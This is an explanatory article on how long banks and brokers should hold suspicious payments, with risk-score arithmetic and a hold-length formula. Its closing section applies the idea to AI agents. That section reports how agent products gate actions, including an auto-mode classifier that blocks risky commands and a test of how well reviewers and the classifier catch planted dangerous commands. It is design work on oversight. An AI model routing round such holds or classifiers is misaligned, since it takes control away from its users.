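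Firms in open banking had a more specific complaint. Their services let a customer start a payment from her bank account through another company, often at an online checkout. If her bank delays the payment, the shop may assume that she has cancelled and not send the goods, even though the money arrives days later. The firms asked for an exemption, or at least a duty on banks to tell them about delays. Some respondents replied that notifying the firms would add to the pressure on banks during the four days and might alert a suspect.

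The FCA said it had no scope to exempt any type of payment and imposed no duty to notify, but it promised to consider the matter in its wider work on open banking. It told banks to treat these payments like any others unless they have objective, documented reasons not to. This instruction also helps address a concern, reported by Vixio, that banks would single out payments to accounts at newer financial technology firms. John Burns, a former regulator, said the recipient's choice of such a firm would not by itself be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

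Respondents also warned that, whatever the deadline, a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. They asked the FCA to confirm that a bank could use the delay to persuade the victim not to pay, and the final guidance states that nothing in regulation 86 prevents this.

### Staged holds at American brokers

American brokers can hold some customers' money for much longer under a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the broker reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The broker may hold such a customer's withdrawal or securities trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially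 exploiting the customer.

The hold comes in stages, and the broker has to do more to justify each one:

| Stage | Extra business days | Running total | What the broker needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hold | 15 | 15 | A reasonable belief in exploitation, and an immediate internal review |
| First extension | 10 | 25 | An internal review that supports the belief |
| Second extension | 30 | 55 | The same, and a report to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court |

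Within two business days of the first hold, the broker must notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and the customer's trusted contact, a person she has named for the broker to call if it is worried about her. It can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The rule covers abuse of a power of attorney as well as deception by strangers, so a suspect may be someone authorised to trade on the account. A regulator, agency or court can end the hold early or extend it further.

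Under the rule's safe harbour, a broker who follows the procedure does not breach certain other FINRA rules by withholding a customer's money. The rule does not require brokers to place holds.

The limit remains 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless the SEC approves a longer one. In August 2026, FINRA (2026) reported that it had asked the SEC to approve three more extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists the notice for the filing under 3 September 2026.

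The case for longer holds is that public agencies are slow. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), brokers report that investigators often have not finished, and sometimes have not replied, when the 55 days expire. The national association of adult protective services, the agencies that look into such cases, says financial investigations can take more than a year.

FINRA's numbers are weaker support. They come from a survey of brokers in 2020, when the limit was still 25 business days. About 53 per cent of the firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within that time. For matters that took longer, about 59 per cent of respondents gave an average of 51 to 100 business days. FINRA infers that most matters end within 55 days, but the survey counted firms, and a firm could answer yes because of one slow case among hundreds. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many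 customers need a longer hold.

The proposed extensions also depend on a different kind of justification. The broker has to review the evidence to extend a hold from 15 days to 25, and report it to extend the hold to 55. To go beyond 55 days, the broker would have to still believe there was exploitation, ask the authority for an update and get no reply. A customer could lose the use of her money for another 18 weeks because an agency was too busy to reply, even if nobody had learned anything new about her case.

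The brokers' trade body, SIFMA (2026), supports the 145 days but would like to ask the authorities for an extension every 45 days instead of every 30. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that another industry group, the ASA, objected to what its president called "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. FINRA acknowledges that customers may miss investments or urgent payments and may resent the intrusion, but says it cannot estimate how large these harms are.

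The same filing would create a shorter hold for adults of any age. FINRA first suggested five business days, then doubled that to ten after firms and advocacy groups asked for more time. According to InvestmentNews, FINRA argues in the filing that ten days would make it easier for firms to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps meet her in person. FINRA had earlier justified treating older customers differently on the grounds that agencies exist to investigate their cases and that a retired person living on her savings has less chance of earning the money back.

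The first reason concerns how long it takes to get a useful answer, and the second concerns the stakes. Neither means that an older customer's withdrawal is more likely to be fraudulent. A hold schedule can reasonably depend on that time, the stakes, and the likelihood of fraud, but it is easier to check if its designer estimates each separately.

### How a bank builds a risk score

The bank starts with the facts its computers can obtain about a payment before the money leaves. Each fact may point to fraud but usually has an innocent explanation.

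| Input | Why it may point to fraud | A common innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount relative to the customer's habits | Criminals try to take as much as they can | She is buying a car |
| Payee novelty | Most victims have never paid the criminal before | She has a new plumber |
| Device | A thief logs in from a phone the bank has never seen | She has replaced her phone |
| Time and pace | A victim under pressure makes several payments in an hour | She pays all her bills on payday |
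| Recipient's account | The account is new, or money leaves it as soon as it arrives | A new business is paying its suppliers |

An input to a risk score can be valuable against one kind of fraud and nearly useless against another. An unfamiliar device is good evidence of a stolen login, but checking the device helps little in detecting APP fraud, because the real customer makes the payment from her own phone.

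The bank then labels a large set of past payments as fraudulent or legitimate, based on what people later reported. It fits a statistical model to them, meaning a computer searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. A sensible test uses payments made after those in the training data, because the model will be used on future payments.

In the simplest common model, logistic regression, each input multiplies the odds of fraud by some factor. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also, using invented factors, that a new payee multiplies the odds by 8, an amount far above the customer's habit by 5, and a recently opened recipient account by 10. Together they multiply the odds by 400. The odds are then 400 to 9,999, a probability of about 3.8 per cent.

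The model has to estimate the effects of these factors together. People often have good reasons to pay large sums to new payees, so a bank that measured each factor's effect separately and multiplied the results would probably count some of the same evidence twice. More complex models combine many small decision trees, each of which splits payments by a series of yes-or-no questions. They can capture combinations, such as a new payee raising the risk only when the amount is also large. But staff find it harder to explain a high score from these models, and a British bank has to tell the customer why it delayed a payment.

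A score can rank payments well and still be wrong as a probability. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, among payments with a score of 2 per cent, about 2 in 100 turn out to be fraudulent. The FCA uses the word more loosely when it tells firms to calibrate their technology so that it detects fraud with little effect on legitimate payments. Achieving this depends on both where the bank sets its cut-offs and whether the probabilities are right.

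Rare events make calibration easy to spoil. Imagine a bank with 10 million past payments, of which 1,000 were fraudulent. To give the model a more balanced set of examples, it keeps every fraud and only 1 in 100 of the legitimate payments. Frauds now make up about 1 per cent of the training data instead of 0.01 per cent, and the odds that the model produces are about 100 times too high. The correction is simple:

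true odds = model's odds × share of legitimate payments kept

If the model gives a payment a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent, the implied odds of fraud are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 1 to 100, a chance of about 1 per cent. Leaving out the correction does not change how payments rank, so a bank that looks only at rankings may not notice the mistake until it uses the scores to calculate expected losses.

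Checking calibration also takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 payments with a score of 0.1 per cent, the bank should find about 10 frauds, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, a bank could give every payment a score of 0.01 per cent and the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help the bank decide which payments to hold.

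Finally, the bank chooses cut-offs that sort the scores into tiers. It might release every payment scoring below 0.1 per cent, hold those above that and send the customer an automated message, and have an investigator call about the highest-scoring ones. Where the cut-offs should go depends on the bank's staff, the losses at stake and how much delay it is prepared to impose, so the model cannot determine them.

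### Why most held payments are legitimate

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a risk score flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones. A bank that holds every flagged payment will hold 80 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1.6 per cent of the payments it holds will be fraudulent.

An investigator needs to know the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent. Many people expect this to be closer to 80 per cent, which is the chance that the score flags a fraudulent payment. It is much lower because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by about 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among legitimate payments produces far more flags than the frauds do.

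Odds give a quick way to check this result. The score flags 80 per cent of frauds and 0.5 per cent of legitimate payments, so a fraud is 160 times as likely to be flagged. Multiplying the starting odds of fraud, 1 to 9,999, by 160 gives 160 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1.6 per cent. For half of the held payments to be fraudulent, with the same 80 frauds caught, the score could flag only about 80 legitimate payments in the million. Its error rate on legitimate payments would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to 0.008 per cent.

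Whether 5,000 false holds are acceptable depends partly on how much money the holds save. UK Finance's totals for 2025 imply an average of about £1,110 per fraudulent payment. If all 80 holds on fraudulent payments succeeded, the bank would prevent about £89,000 of losses, or £17.50 for each payment it held. The actual saving would be lower because some holds will fail. £17.50 could justify a text message and a short wait, but it would hardly cover a long phone call with a trained investigator.

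The held payments vary widely around the average, and tiers let banks take advantage of those differences. In the invented breakdown below, the first three bands contain the 5,080 payments that the score flags.

| Score | Payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent | Legitimate payments for each fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 200 | 40 | 20% | 4 |
| 1% to 10% | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 39 |
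| 0.1% to 1% | 3,880 | 15 | 0.4% | 258 |
| Below 0.1% | 994,920 | 20 | 0.002% | About 50,000 |

If the bank raised its cut-off from 0.1 to 1 per cent, it would hold 1,200 payments instead of 5,080 and still catch 65 of the 100 frauds. It would miss 15 more frauds but make 3,865 fewer false holds. An investigator could call all 200 customers in the top band and would find fraud in one case out of five, which is often enough to keep her paying attention.

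A second check raises the proportion of frauds among the remaining payments, as the first did. Suppose staff look at all 5,080 payments on the first business day, clear nine-tenths of the legitimate ones, and keep nine-tenths of the frauds. That leaves about 500 legitimate payments and 72 frauds, so about 13 per cent of the remainder are fraudulent. The British procedure relies on this narrowing, because a flag that is right 1.6 per cent of the time would be poor grounds for suspicion by itself. Staff are meant to use the first day to find better grounds or let the payment go.

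### Payments that scores misjudge

The same kinds of legitimate payment, and sometimes the same customers, repeatedly get misleading scores, whereas the errors in the example fall on legitimate payments at random.

A house deposit is an unusual payment for a customer because it is large and goes to a payee she has never paid, and she may need it to arrive the same day. A bank could let her announce the payment in advance, or it could check whether the recipient's account belongs to a law firm. Advance notice alone is risky because a criminal may pose as her solicitor. In that case the purchase is real and she will answer every question about it honestly, but the account number is false. The useful check is to confirm that number with the solicitor, using contact details from a source other than the message that contained it.

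Some scams produce the opposite error because the repeated payments come to look like a habit. By the fifth payment of a romance scam, the payee is no longer new, and the amount looks normal because the earlier fraudulent payments are now part of the customer's history. The bank can instead compare each payment only with the customer's habits from before this payee appeared, and can keep treating a payee as new for months. But payments to a new landlord or piano teacher would look much the same under these checks.

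The recipient's bank could often tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones, because it can see whether the money leaves at once and whether other strangers are paying into the account, but that information is difficult to get in time. Respondents told the FCA that there was no legal framework or shared system for exchanging information about a delayed payment when the customer submits it. In response, the FCA changed its draft from saying that the two banks "should share" information to encouraging them to do so.

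A new customer has no payment history for the bank to compare a payment with. Banks usually start with the average for similar customers and give the customer's own record more weight as it grows. One simple method counts the group average as a fixed number of extra payments, say 20. If the group's average payment is £100 and a new customer has made five payments averaging £40, the bank estimates her average as (5 × £40 + 20 × £100) ÷ 25, or £88. After 200 payments with the same £40 average, the estimate is about £45. The method works badly for customers who are unlike the group. For example, someone who has just moved to the country with her savings may not resemble either students or retired customers, and she is likely to make several large payments to new recipients in her first month.

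Models also lag behind new scams. A model trained on last year's frauds has no examples of a scam that began last week. Examples may take a long time to appear, because a payment is labelled legitimate until somebody reports it, and some victims take years to realise what has happened. If people have reported only half of recent frauds, a model trained on recent payments will estimate probabilities of fraud about half as high as they should be. Older payments are labelled more reliably, but they don't include the newest scams.

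Banks can retrain their models often and add hand-written rules as soon as they hear of a new scam. They can also look for unusual payments, which requires no examples of fraud, but the FCA has objected that such payments are often innocent. The FCA's list of risk factors failed partly because of the same ageing problem. Another disadvantage of a published list is that criminals can read it.

Another mistake is to use the amount of a payment as a stand-in for harm. A larger amount may make fraud more likely and does make it costlier, but a single "risk" number can mix the two effects so that its meaning is unclear. A clearer method is to estimate the probability of fraud first, then multiply it by the possible loss. A £50,000 payment with a 0.2 per cent chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of £100. A £500 payment with a 10 per cent chance has an expected loss of only £50, although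 it is fifty times as likely to be fraudulent. A bank would investigate the £50,000 payment first if it ranked payments by expected loss, but the £500 payment first if it ranked them by probability.

Even the expected loss in pounds doesn't measure hardship, since the £500 might be all that a customer has until payday. Singapore's rule deals with this by measuring a withdrawal as a share of the balance, and FINRA's by giving extra protection to people who may be unable to replace their savings. A bank doesn't have enough information to do the same for every payment, because it can see the accounts a customer holds with it but not her savings elsewhere, her debts or the relatives who could help her.

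Some groups can also face more errors than others. People with irregular incomes make irregular payments, and recent arrivals have short records, so a score based on past behaviour will tend to cause more frequent holds on their legitimate payments. The FCA concluded in its draft guidance that the British power would not materially affect groups protected by equality law, and that it was likely to be particularly valuable to older and disabled people, who suffer greater harm from APP fraud. The power may well help them by preventing fraud, but they could also face more false holds, and the only way to find out is to count those holds. The final guidance partly addresses this because it asks firms to record whether the payer in each delayed transaction appeared vulnerable.

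Removing age or nationality from the model often fails to even out false holds between groups, because the age of the account, the type of phone and the time of day can together reveal much of the same information. A bank could instead compare the rate of false holds in each group and adjust the cut-offs until the rates match.

That creates another difficulty if criminals deceive some groups more often than others. Suppose that 1 payment in 5,000 is fraudulent in one group and 1 in 20,000 in another, and that the score flags 80 per cent of the frauds and 0.5 per cent of the legitimate payments in both. The two groups have the same rate of false holds, but about 3.1 per cent of the held payments in the first group are fraudulent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the second. The bank is therefore holding the second group's payments on evidence only a quarter as strong. If it demands equally strong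 evidence for both groups, it will hold a larger share of the first group's legitimate payments. Better inputs can reduce both kinds of unfairness, but as long as the fraud rates differ and the score makes mistakes, the bank has to decide which kind it is more willing to defend to the customers who are waiting.

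## Calculating how long to hold

A risk score helps a bank choose which payments to hold, but not how long to hold them. To decide that, the bank has to weigh the losses another hour of waiting is likely to prevent against the harm the delay does to honest customers. A short formula can illustrate this reasoning, though it doesn't describe any bank's practice.

### The formula

It needs five quantities:

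- p is the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
- L is the stakes, here the money lost if a fraudulent payment goes through, after any recovery.
- λ (lambda) is the discovery rate, the chance per hour that somebody recognises a fraud while the bank holds the payment.
- q is the share of frauds that anybody could discover during a hold, however long it lasted.
- c is the delay cost, or what an hour's wait costs the payer of a legitimate payment.

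Without a hold, the expected loss is p × L.

A hold reduces that loss because people discover some of the frauds before the money leaves. If the chance of discovery stays constant, the number of discoverable frauds not yet discovered falls by the same proportion every hour, and a share e^(−λt) remains after t hours. At a discovery rate (λ) of 0.5 per hour, 61 per cent remain after one hour, 37 per cent after two and 22 per cent after three. The first hour removes 39 per cent rather than 50 because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking number. The other frauds, a share 1 − q of the total, go through however long the hold lasts.

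The wait costs honest payers (1 − p)ct on average. Adding the two costs gives

expected cost = pL(1 − q + q·e^(−λt)) + (1 − p)ct

The bank should keep holding for as long as the next hour saves more than it costs. After t hours, waiting saves money at a rate of λqpL·e^(−λt) per hour and costs (1 − p)c per hour. The two are equal when

t* = (1/λ) · ln(λqpL / ((1 − p)c))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, even the first minutes cost more than they save, and the bank should release the payment at once.

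### Four worked examples

Suppose the discovery rate is 0.5 per hour, every fraud is discoverable (q = 1), and an hour's delay costs an honest payer $0.50. These figures and the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Payment | Probability of fraud | Best hold | Expected cost without a hold | Expected cost with the best hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 to a known payee | 0.1% | None | $0.20 | $0.20 |
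| $10,000 to a known payee | 0.1% | 4.6 hours | $10.00 | $3.30 |
| $10,000 to a new payee | 1% | 9.2 hours | $100.00 | $5.56 |
| $100,000 to a new payee | 1% | 13.8 hours | $1,000.00 | $7.84 |

For the second payment, λqpL is 0.5 × 1 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 5, and (1 − p)c is just under 0.5. Their ratio is about 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. Dividing that by λ, which is 0.5, gives a hold of about 4.6 hours.

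The last payment has a hundred times the expected loss of the second, but its hold is only three times as long. Every 4.6 hours of holding removes 90 per cent of the remaining expected loss, so a tenfold increase in the amount adds only 4.6 hours to the hold, and doubling the amount adds 1.4. The bank releases all three payments when the remaining expected loss has fallen to about $1, because after that, another hour of holding saves less than the 50 cents it costs.

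A payment whose expected loss starts below $1 therefore gets no hold. With these figures, that covers payments of up to about $1,000 to known payees and $100 to new ones.

The calculation assumes that an hour's delay costs the same on a $200 payment as on a $100,000 one. If the delay cost is instead proportional to the amount, L cancels out of the fraction and the hold no longer depends on the amount. At 0.005 per cent of the payment per hour, which is still $0.50 on $10,000, every payment to a known payee is held for 4.6 hours and every payment to a new payee for 9.2. Actual delay costs probably fall between these two cases, since lost interest grows with the amount but annoyance mostly doesn't. A threshold like India's ₹10,000 is easiest to defend if delay costs rise more slowly than amounts do.

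The cost of a delay can also rise suddenly. If a home buyer will lose her purchase unless the money arrives by 3 pm, an hour's hold in the morning costs her almost nothing, but the same hold at 2.30 pm may cost her thousands. The bank should usually finish its enquiries before such a deadline, even if the formula gives a longer hold.

### Similar calculations elsewhere

Software developers face much the same choice when they decide how long to test a program. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets out a model by Goel and Okumoto in which testers find a(1 − e^(−bt)) faults by time t, where a is the expected total number of faults and b is a discovery rate. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), fixing a fault after release generally costs much more than fixing it during testing,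 but every week of testing delays the product. The formula for the testing time that minimises the total cost is a logarithm of the same form as the one for payments.

In this model, if delay is very expensive, the developer should release without testing, which corresponds to releasing a payment immediately. If faults after release are very expensive compared with the system's usefulness, nobody should use the system.

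The second result corresponds to refusing the payment, and q determines when that makes sense. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, assumes that wrongly refusing a transfer causes harm worth R$50 plus 2 per cent of the amount. On a R$10,000 transfer, that is R$250. If half of all frauds are undiscoverable, even a very long hold leaves an expected loss of p × R$5,000, so refusing is cheaper once p exceeds about 5 per cent. A British bank might have no right to refuse a payment on such weak evidence.

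Some blockchain services use a hold to give people time to object. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it, and anyone can challenge a false result during a waiting period. An attacker may try to keep the challenge off the blockchain until the period ends. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) gives an example in which an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of suppressing the challenge in each 12-second block, and one million ether, Ethereum's currency, is at stake. After six hours, or 1,800 blocks, the expected value of the attack is 1,000,000 × 0.99^1800, or about 0.014 ether. The expected value falls exponentially as the waiting period gets longer, as in the payment formula.

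*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) gives the waiting period for the major optimistic rollups as roughly seven days, though six hours would seem to be plenty. One reason is that a challenge takes several moves, and the attacker may suppress any of them. A long period also gives people time to organise a response if an attack succeeds. Banks face a milder version of this problem, since a victim who recognises the fraud still has to reach the bank and cancel the payment.

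### Uneven discovery

The formula assumes that discovery is equally likely in every hour of the hold, but a bank learns that a cheque is bad when the other bank returns it. If a bad cheque always comes back after 72 hours, a 48-hour hold delays the customer by two days without catching any bad cheques, so the only sensible choices are no hold and a 72-hour hold. If delay costs $0.50 per hour and there is a 1 per cent chance that the cheque is bad, a 72-hour hold is worthwhile for cheques above about $3,600.

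Office hours have a similar effect. Suppose only the bank's staff can discover a fraud, at the same rate of 0.5 per hour, and they work from 9 am to 5 pm. If a customer orders the $10,000 payment to a known payee at 9 am, the bank should hold it until about 1.40 pm. If she orders it at 4 pm, the expected loss falls from $10 to about $6 by 5 pm. Holding the payment until the staff return would cost $8, so the bank should release it at 5 pm. If the same amount is going to a new payee, the expected loss at 5 pm is still about $61, so the bank should hold the payment until 5 pm the next day. Fraudsters could exploit this rule by having victims pay known accounts late in the afternoon.

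Victims also differ in how quickly they report fraud. Zeimarani and colleagues model Brazilian victims as two groups, using complaint statistics from the country's central bank. About 35 per cent report quickly, after a median of 20 minutes, and the rest take a median of 120 hours. If the payment formula includes both groups, each with a constant discovery rate that matches its median, the best hold for a $10,000 payment to a new payee becomes about three hours, which is long enough for nearly all the quick victims to report. For $20,000 it becomes about three days. After the quick victims have reported, each further hour saves about 37 cents on the smaller payment, which is less than the delay cost, and about 75 cents on the larger one, which is more.

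So the rule that a hold's length should grow with the logarithm of the stakes can be badly wrong. Slow discovery doesn't always justify a longer hold either. If frauds take 100 hours to discover on average, the best hold for the $10,000 payment to a new payee is about 70 hours, which catches only half of them. If they take 250 hours, the best hold is zero. It is also zero for investment scams that victims take years to recognise, unless the bank investigates.

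The logarithm also limits the harm from errors in p. If the bank's estimate is ten times too high, it holds the payment about 4.6 hours too long. Treating the known payee of the $10,000 payment as new would add $1.41 to the payment's expected cost. The opposite mistake, giving a new payee the shorter hold, would add $6.71. A bank that is unsure of p should therefore lean towards the longer hold, at least for payments that clearly warrant a hold. Payments near the bottom of the scale are far more common, and overestimating p for them mainly creates unnecessary holds.

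### The golden hour

The Reserve Bank of India gave no data on how quickly the chance of stopping stolen money falls during the "golden hour", and it asked respondents whether an hour was a reasonable delay.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that the useful period after a payment may be much shorter. Zeimarani and colleagues cite a case from the central bank's training material in which mules forwarded the money two to four minutes after receiving it. The criminals moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in under five hours. A bank needs one to three minutes to notify another, so a victim would have had to report the fraud almost immediately. In 2025, Brazil's recovery scheme returned only 9 per cent of the money in the claims it accepted, and 52 per cent was unrecoverable because the receiving account no longer held enough.

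This is a good reason to hold the money before it leaves, but the length of the hold should depend on how soon somebody recognises the fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that on one real system, only 1 per cent of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days.

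A constant discovery rate of 0.015 per hour, about a thirtieth of the rate in the worked examples, roughly fits those figures. At 0.015 per hour, the best hold for a $10,000 payment to a new payee would be about three days, and the same payment to a known payee would not be held.

Card fraud is an imperfect guide, however, because a cardholder whose details were stolen may not know about the payment until she checks her statement. A victim of APP fraud made the payment herself, and her bank can warn her during the hold. The bank may also find evidence of fraud before the victim does. In the same card data, more than 90 per cent of accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, which the bank could examine.

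Another way to test the one-hour delay is to work out what would make it the right length. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) does this for factory inspections by fixing an inspection time and finding the penalties that would make it optimal. For the $10,000 payment to a new payee, one hour is best if frauds take about eight minutes to discover on average. At the original discovery rate, one hour is best if an hour's delay costs an honest payer about $31. That might be true of someone buying a used car from an impatient seller, but probably not of most customers.

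A stronger argument for a one-hour hold would be that it outlasts most fraudsters' phone calls, but a central bank would need to know how long those calls last to set the length that way.

### Too many holds for the reviewers

The formula also assumes that honest customers wait the full period, as they do under Singapore's rule unless they ask the bank to verify the payment. But staff who review held payments can release honest ones early. If they clear honest payments as quickly as they catch fraudulent ones, the formula no longer gives a length for the hold. Either the payment isn't worth reviewing, or the bank should hold it until a reviewer decides.

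How long that takes depends on how many other payments are waiting. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of six minutes per payment, or ten an hour, and recognises every fraud she sees. Payments arrive at random, and her review times vary. In the standard queueing model for this situation, the discovery rate is the number of payments she can review per hour minus the number that arrive per hour. The table shows the results once the queue has settled, if the bank releases any payment she hasn't reached within four hours.

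| Payments held per hour | Average time until decision | Discovery rate per hour | Frauds released unreviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.0 | 2% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 0.5 | 14% |
| 9.8 | 5 hours | 0.2 | 45% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 0.1 | 67% |

(The model has her work through expired payments too. If she skipped them, the queue would be shorter, but many frauds would still go through unreviewed.)

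If the bank raises its holds from 9 an hour to 9.9, an increase of 10 per cent, it catches about a third as many frauds as before. The extra payments are probably low-risk ones it used to let through, but they delay the review of every high-risk payment behind them in the queue. A hold that looks worthwhile by itself can therefore make the whole schedule worse.

Zeimarani and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulation. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation any transfer that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. One rule held transfers that scored above a fixed cut-off and refused those above a higher one. With three analysts instead of six, the share of its held transfers that went through unreviewed rose from 2 to 77 per cent, and the share of victims' money that the rule stopped before it left fell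 from 57 to 24 per cent.

A second rule raised its cut-off for holding transfers as the queue grew. With three analysts, only 12 per cent of its holds expired, and it still stopped 40 per cent of the money, down from 52. But with a full team, the fixed rule lost less money overall, partly because refusing the highest-scoring transfers took no analyst time.

Scheduling mattered about as much as staff numbers. When the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52 per cent of the fixed rule's holds expired. When it scheduled the same total hours to match when payments arrived, 2 per cent expired. These results depend on the assumptions that analysts take a median of six minutes per case and stop 55 per cent of the scams and 85 per cent of the account takeovers they review.

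### From a formula to a few tiers

A bank would do better to use the formula to design a few tiers of holds than to calculate a separate hold for every payment. Nobody knows the discovery rate accurately enough to justify a figure like 9.2 hours, and tiers are easier to explain.

With the original invented figures, a bank might offer three tiers: no hold, a 4-hour hold and a 12-hour hold. The boundary between two neighbouring tiers is the point where their expected costs are equal, which the bank can calculate.

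| Tier | Expected loss (p × L) | Payment to a known payee | Payment to a new payee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hold | Below $2.30 | Below about $2,300 | Below about $230 |
| 4 hours | $2.30 to $30 | About $2,300 to $30,000 | About $230 to $3,000 |
| 12 hours | Above $30 | Above about $30,000 | Above about $3,000 |

The first boundary is higher than the $1 at which the formula starts to recommend a hold. This is because the best hold for payments between $1 and $2.30 is less than two hours, and holding them for four hours would be worse than not holding them.

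Rounding to tiers adds very little to the expected cost per payment. The next table compares the expected cost under the tiers, the exact formula, and a uniform one-hour delay.

| Payment | Exact formula | Three tiers | One hour for everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 to a known payee | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.62 |
| $10,000 to a known payee | $3.30 | $3.35 | $6.56 |
| $10,000 to a new payee | $5.56 | $6.19 | $61.15 |
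| $100,000 to a new payee | $7.84 | $8.42 | $607.03 |

For any payment with an expected loss of up to $1,000, the three tiers cost at most about $1.70 more than the exact formula. If a bank has to round, it should usually round up, because a hold three hours too short adds about $1.96 to the expected cost, while one three hours too long adds $0.72.

Using the wrong discovery rate raises the expected cost much more than rounding the hold time does. If the true rate is 0.1 per hour instead of 0.5, the $10,000 payment to a new payee has an expected cost of about $36 in the 12-hour tier. The best hold would be 30 hours, at a cost of about $20. A bank with three tiers would therefore gain more from finding out how quickly people discover fraud than from adding a fourth tier.

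## Setting hold lengths for an AI agent's actions

Most AI agents in late 2026 carry out an action at once, refuse it, or stop until a person answers. Few wait for a set time and then go ahead, as a Singaporean bank does with a held transfer. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a study of software that works with people to analyse data, lists four options: no delay, a fixed delay, a delay based on some measurement, and a wait until another party acknowledges the action. Agent products mostly use the first and last of these.

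### What agent products do now

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which used websites and apps on a person's behalf, asked for confirmation before high-impact actions and refused some tasks. Its "watch mode" required the user to supervise it on certain sites. The software vendor Spur reports that OpenAI replaced it on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, which asks before making bookings or payments.

Claude Code, an agent for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscribers. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).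 In this mode a classifier, which is itself a language model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

Anthropic compared the two methods by hiring 1,053 testers and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier caught 937 (89 per cent). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had no code of their own to lose, so people probably do somewhat better on real projects. Still, the decline is a reason to avoid any hold schedule that needs a person to look at every action.

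Software for agents that pay in cryptocurrency is closer to a bank's rules. A wallet from Cobo can allow a payment, deny it or hold it for the owner's approval, and it limits total payments over periods from an hour to 30 days. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a rolling 24-hour limit, above which the owner has to approve the payment with a second identity check. Circle lets owners cap transfers and restrict which programs on the blockchain an agent may use. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) sets out a standard that works much like a payment mandate. The owner states a policy in advance, and the wallet pays only if it has cryptographic proof that the payment complies.

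Some tools already use timed holds. At least one wallet tool for agents scales them to the amount, so small payments go through at once, medium ones wait a few minutes so the owner can cancel, and large ones need approval. PolicyLayer lists a cancellable waiting period among possible controls on agent payments. For email, Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* describes a delay of up to 120 seconds that is the same for every recipient. AutoGPT's *Agent Mail Drafts* explains how an agent can create a draft with a set sending time, which a developer could turn into a timed hold.

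But OpenAI and Anthropic do not list a hold that lengthens with the stakes among their safeguards, and the wallet tools cover only payments. A schedule of hold lengths for everything an office agent does, including emails, deletions and permission changes, is therefore a proposal.

The argument for a timed hold is that approval requests and blocks both work badly for actions of moderate risk. If the user is in a meeting, a request for approval stops the work until she returns. A block refuses every action that is flagged by mistake. A timed hold gives her a chance to stop the action, but lets it go ahead if she says nothing.

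### Translating the banking signals

| What a bank looks at | Equivalent for an agent | Example that calls for a longer hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Money, records or people affected | An email to 140 customers instead of one |
| Payee novelty | A recipient, site or system not used before | A first message to an outside address |
| Unusual payment | Departure from the assigned task | A change to a payroll record while the agent is arranging a meeting |
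| Account age | The agent's record on this kind of action | Its first refund, after hundreds of calendar invitations |

Software should take the numbers for the first row from the action itself. A mailing list is one address but may reach 400 people, and a one-line database command can change every record in a table.

In judging whether a recipient is new, the organisation's history usually matters more than the agent's. If a firm has bought paper from the same supplier for ten years, the agent's first order there is not really a payment to a new recipient. The agent also shouldn't be able to make a recipient count as familiar on its own, so adding an address to an approved list needs its own hold, like the 12-hour hold at DBS.

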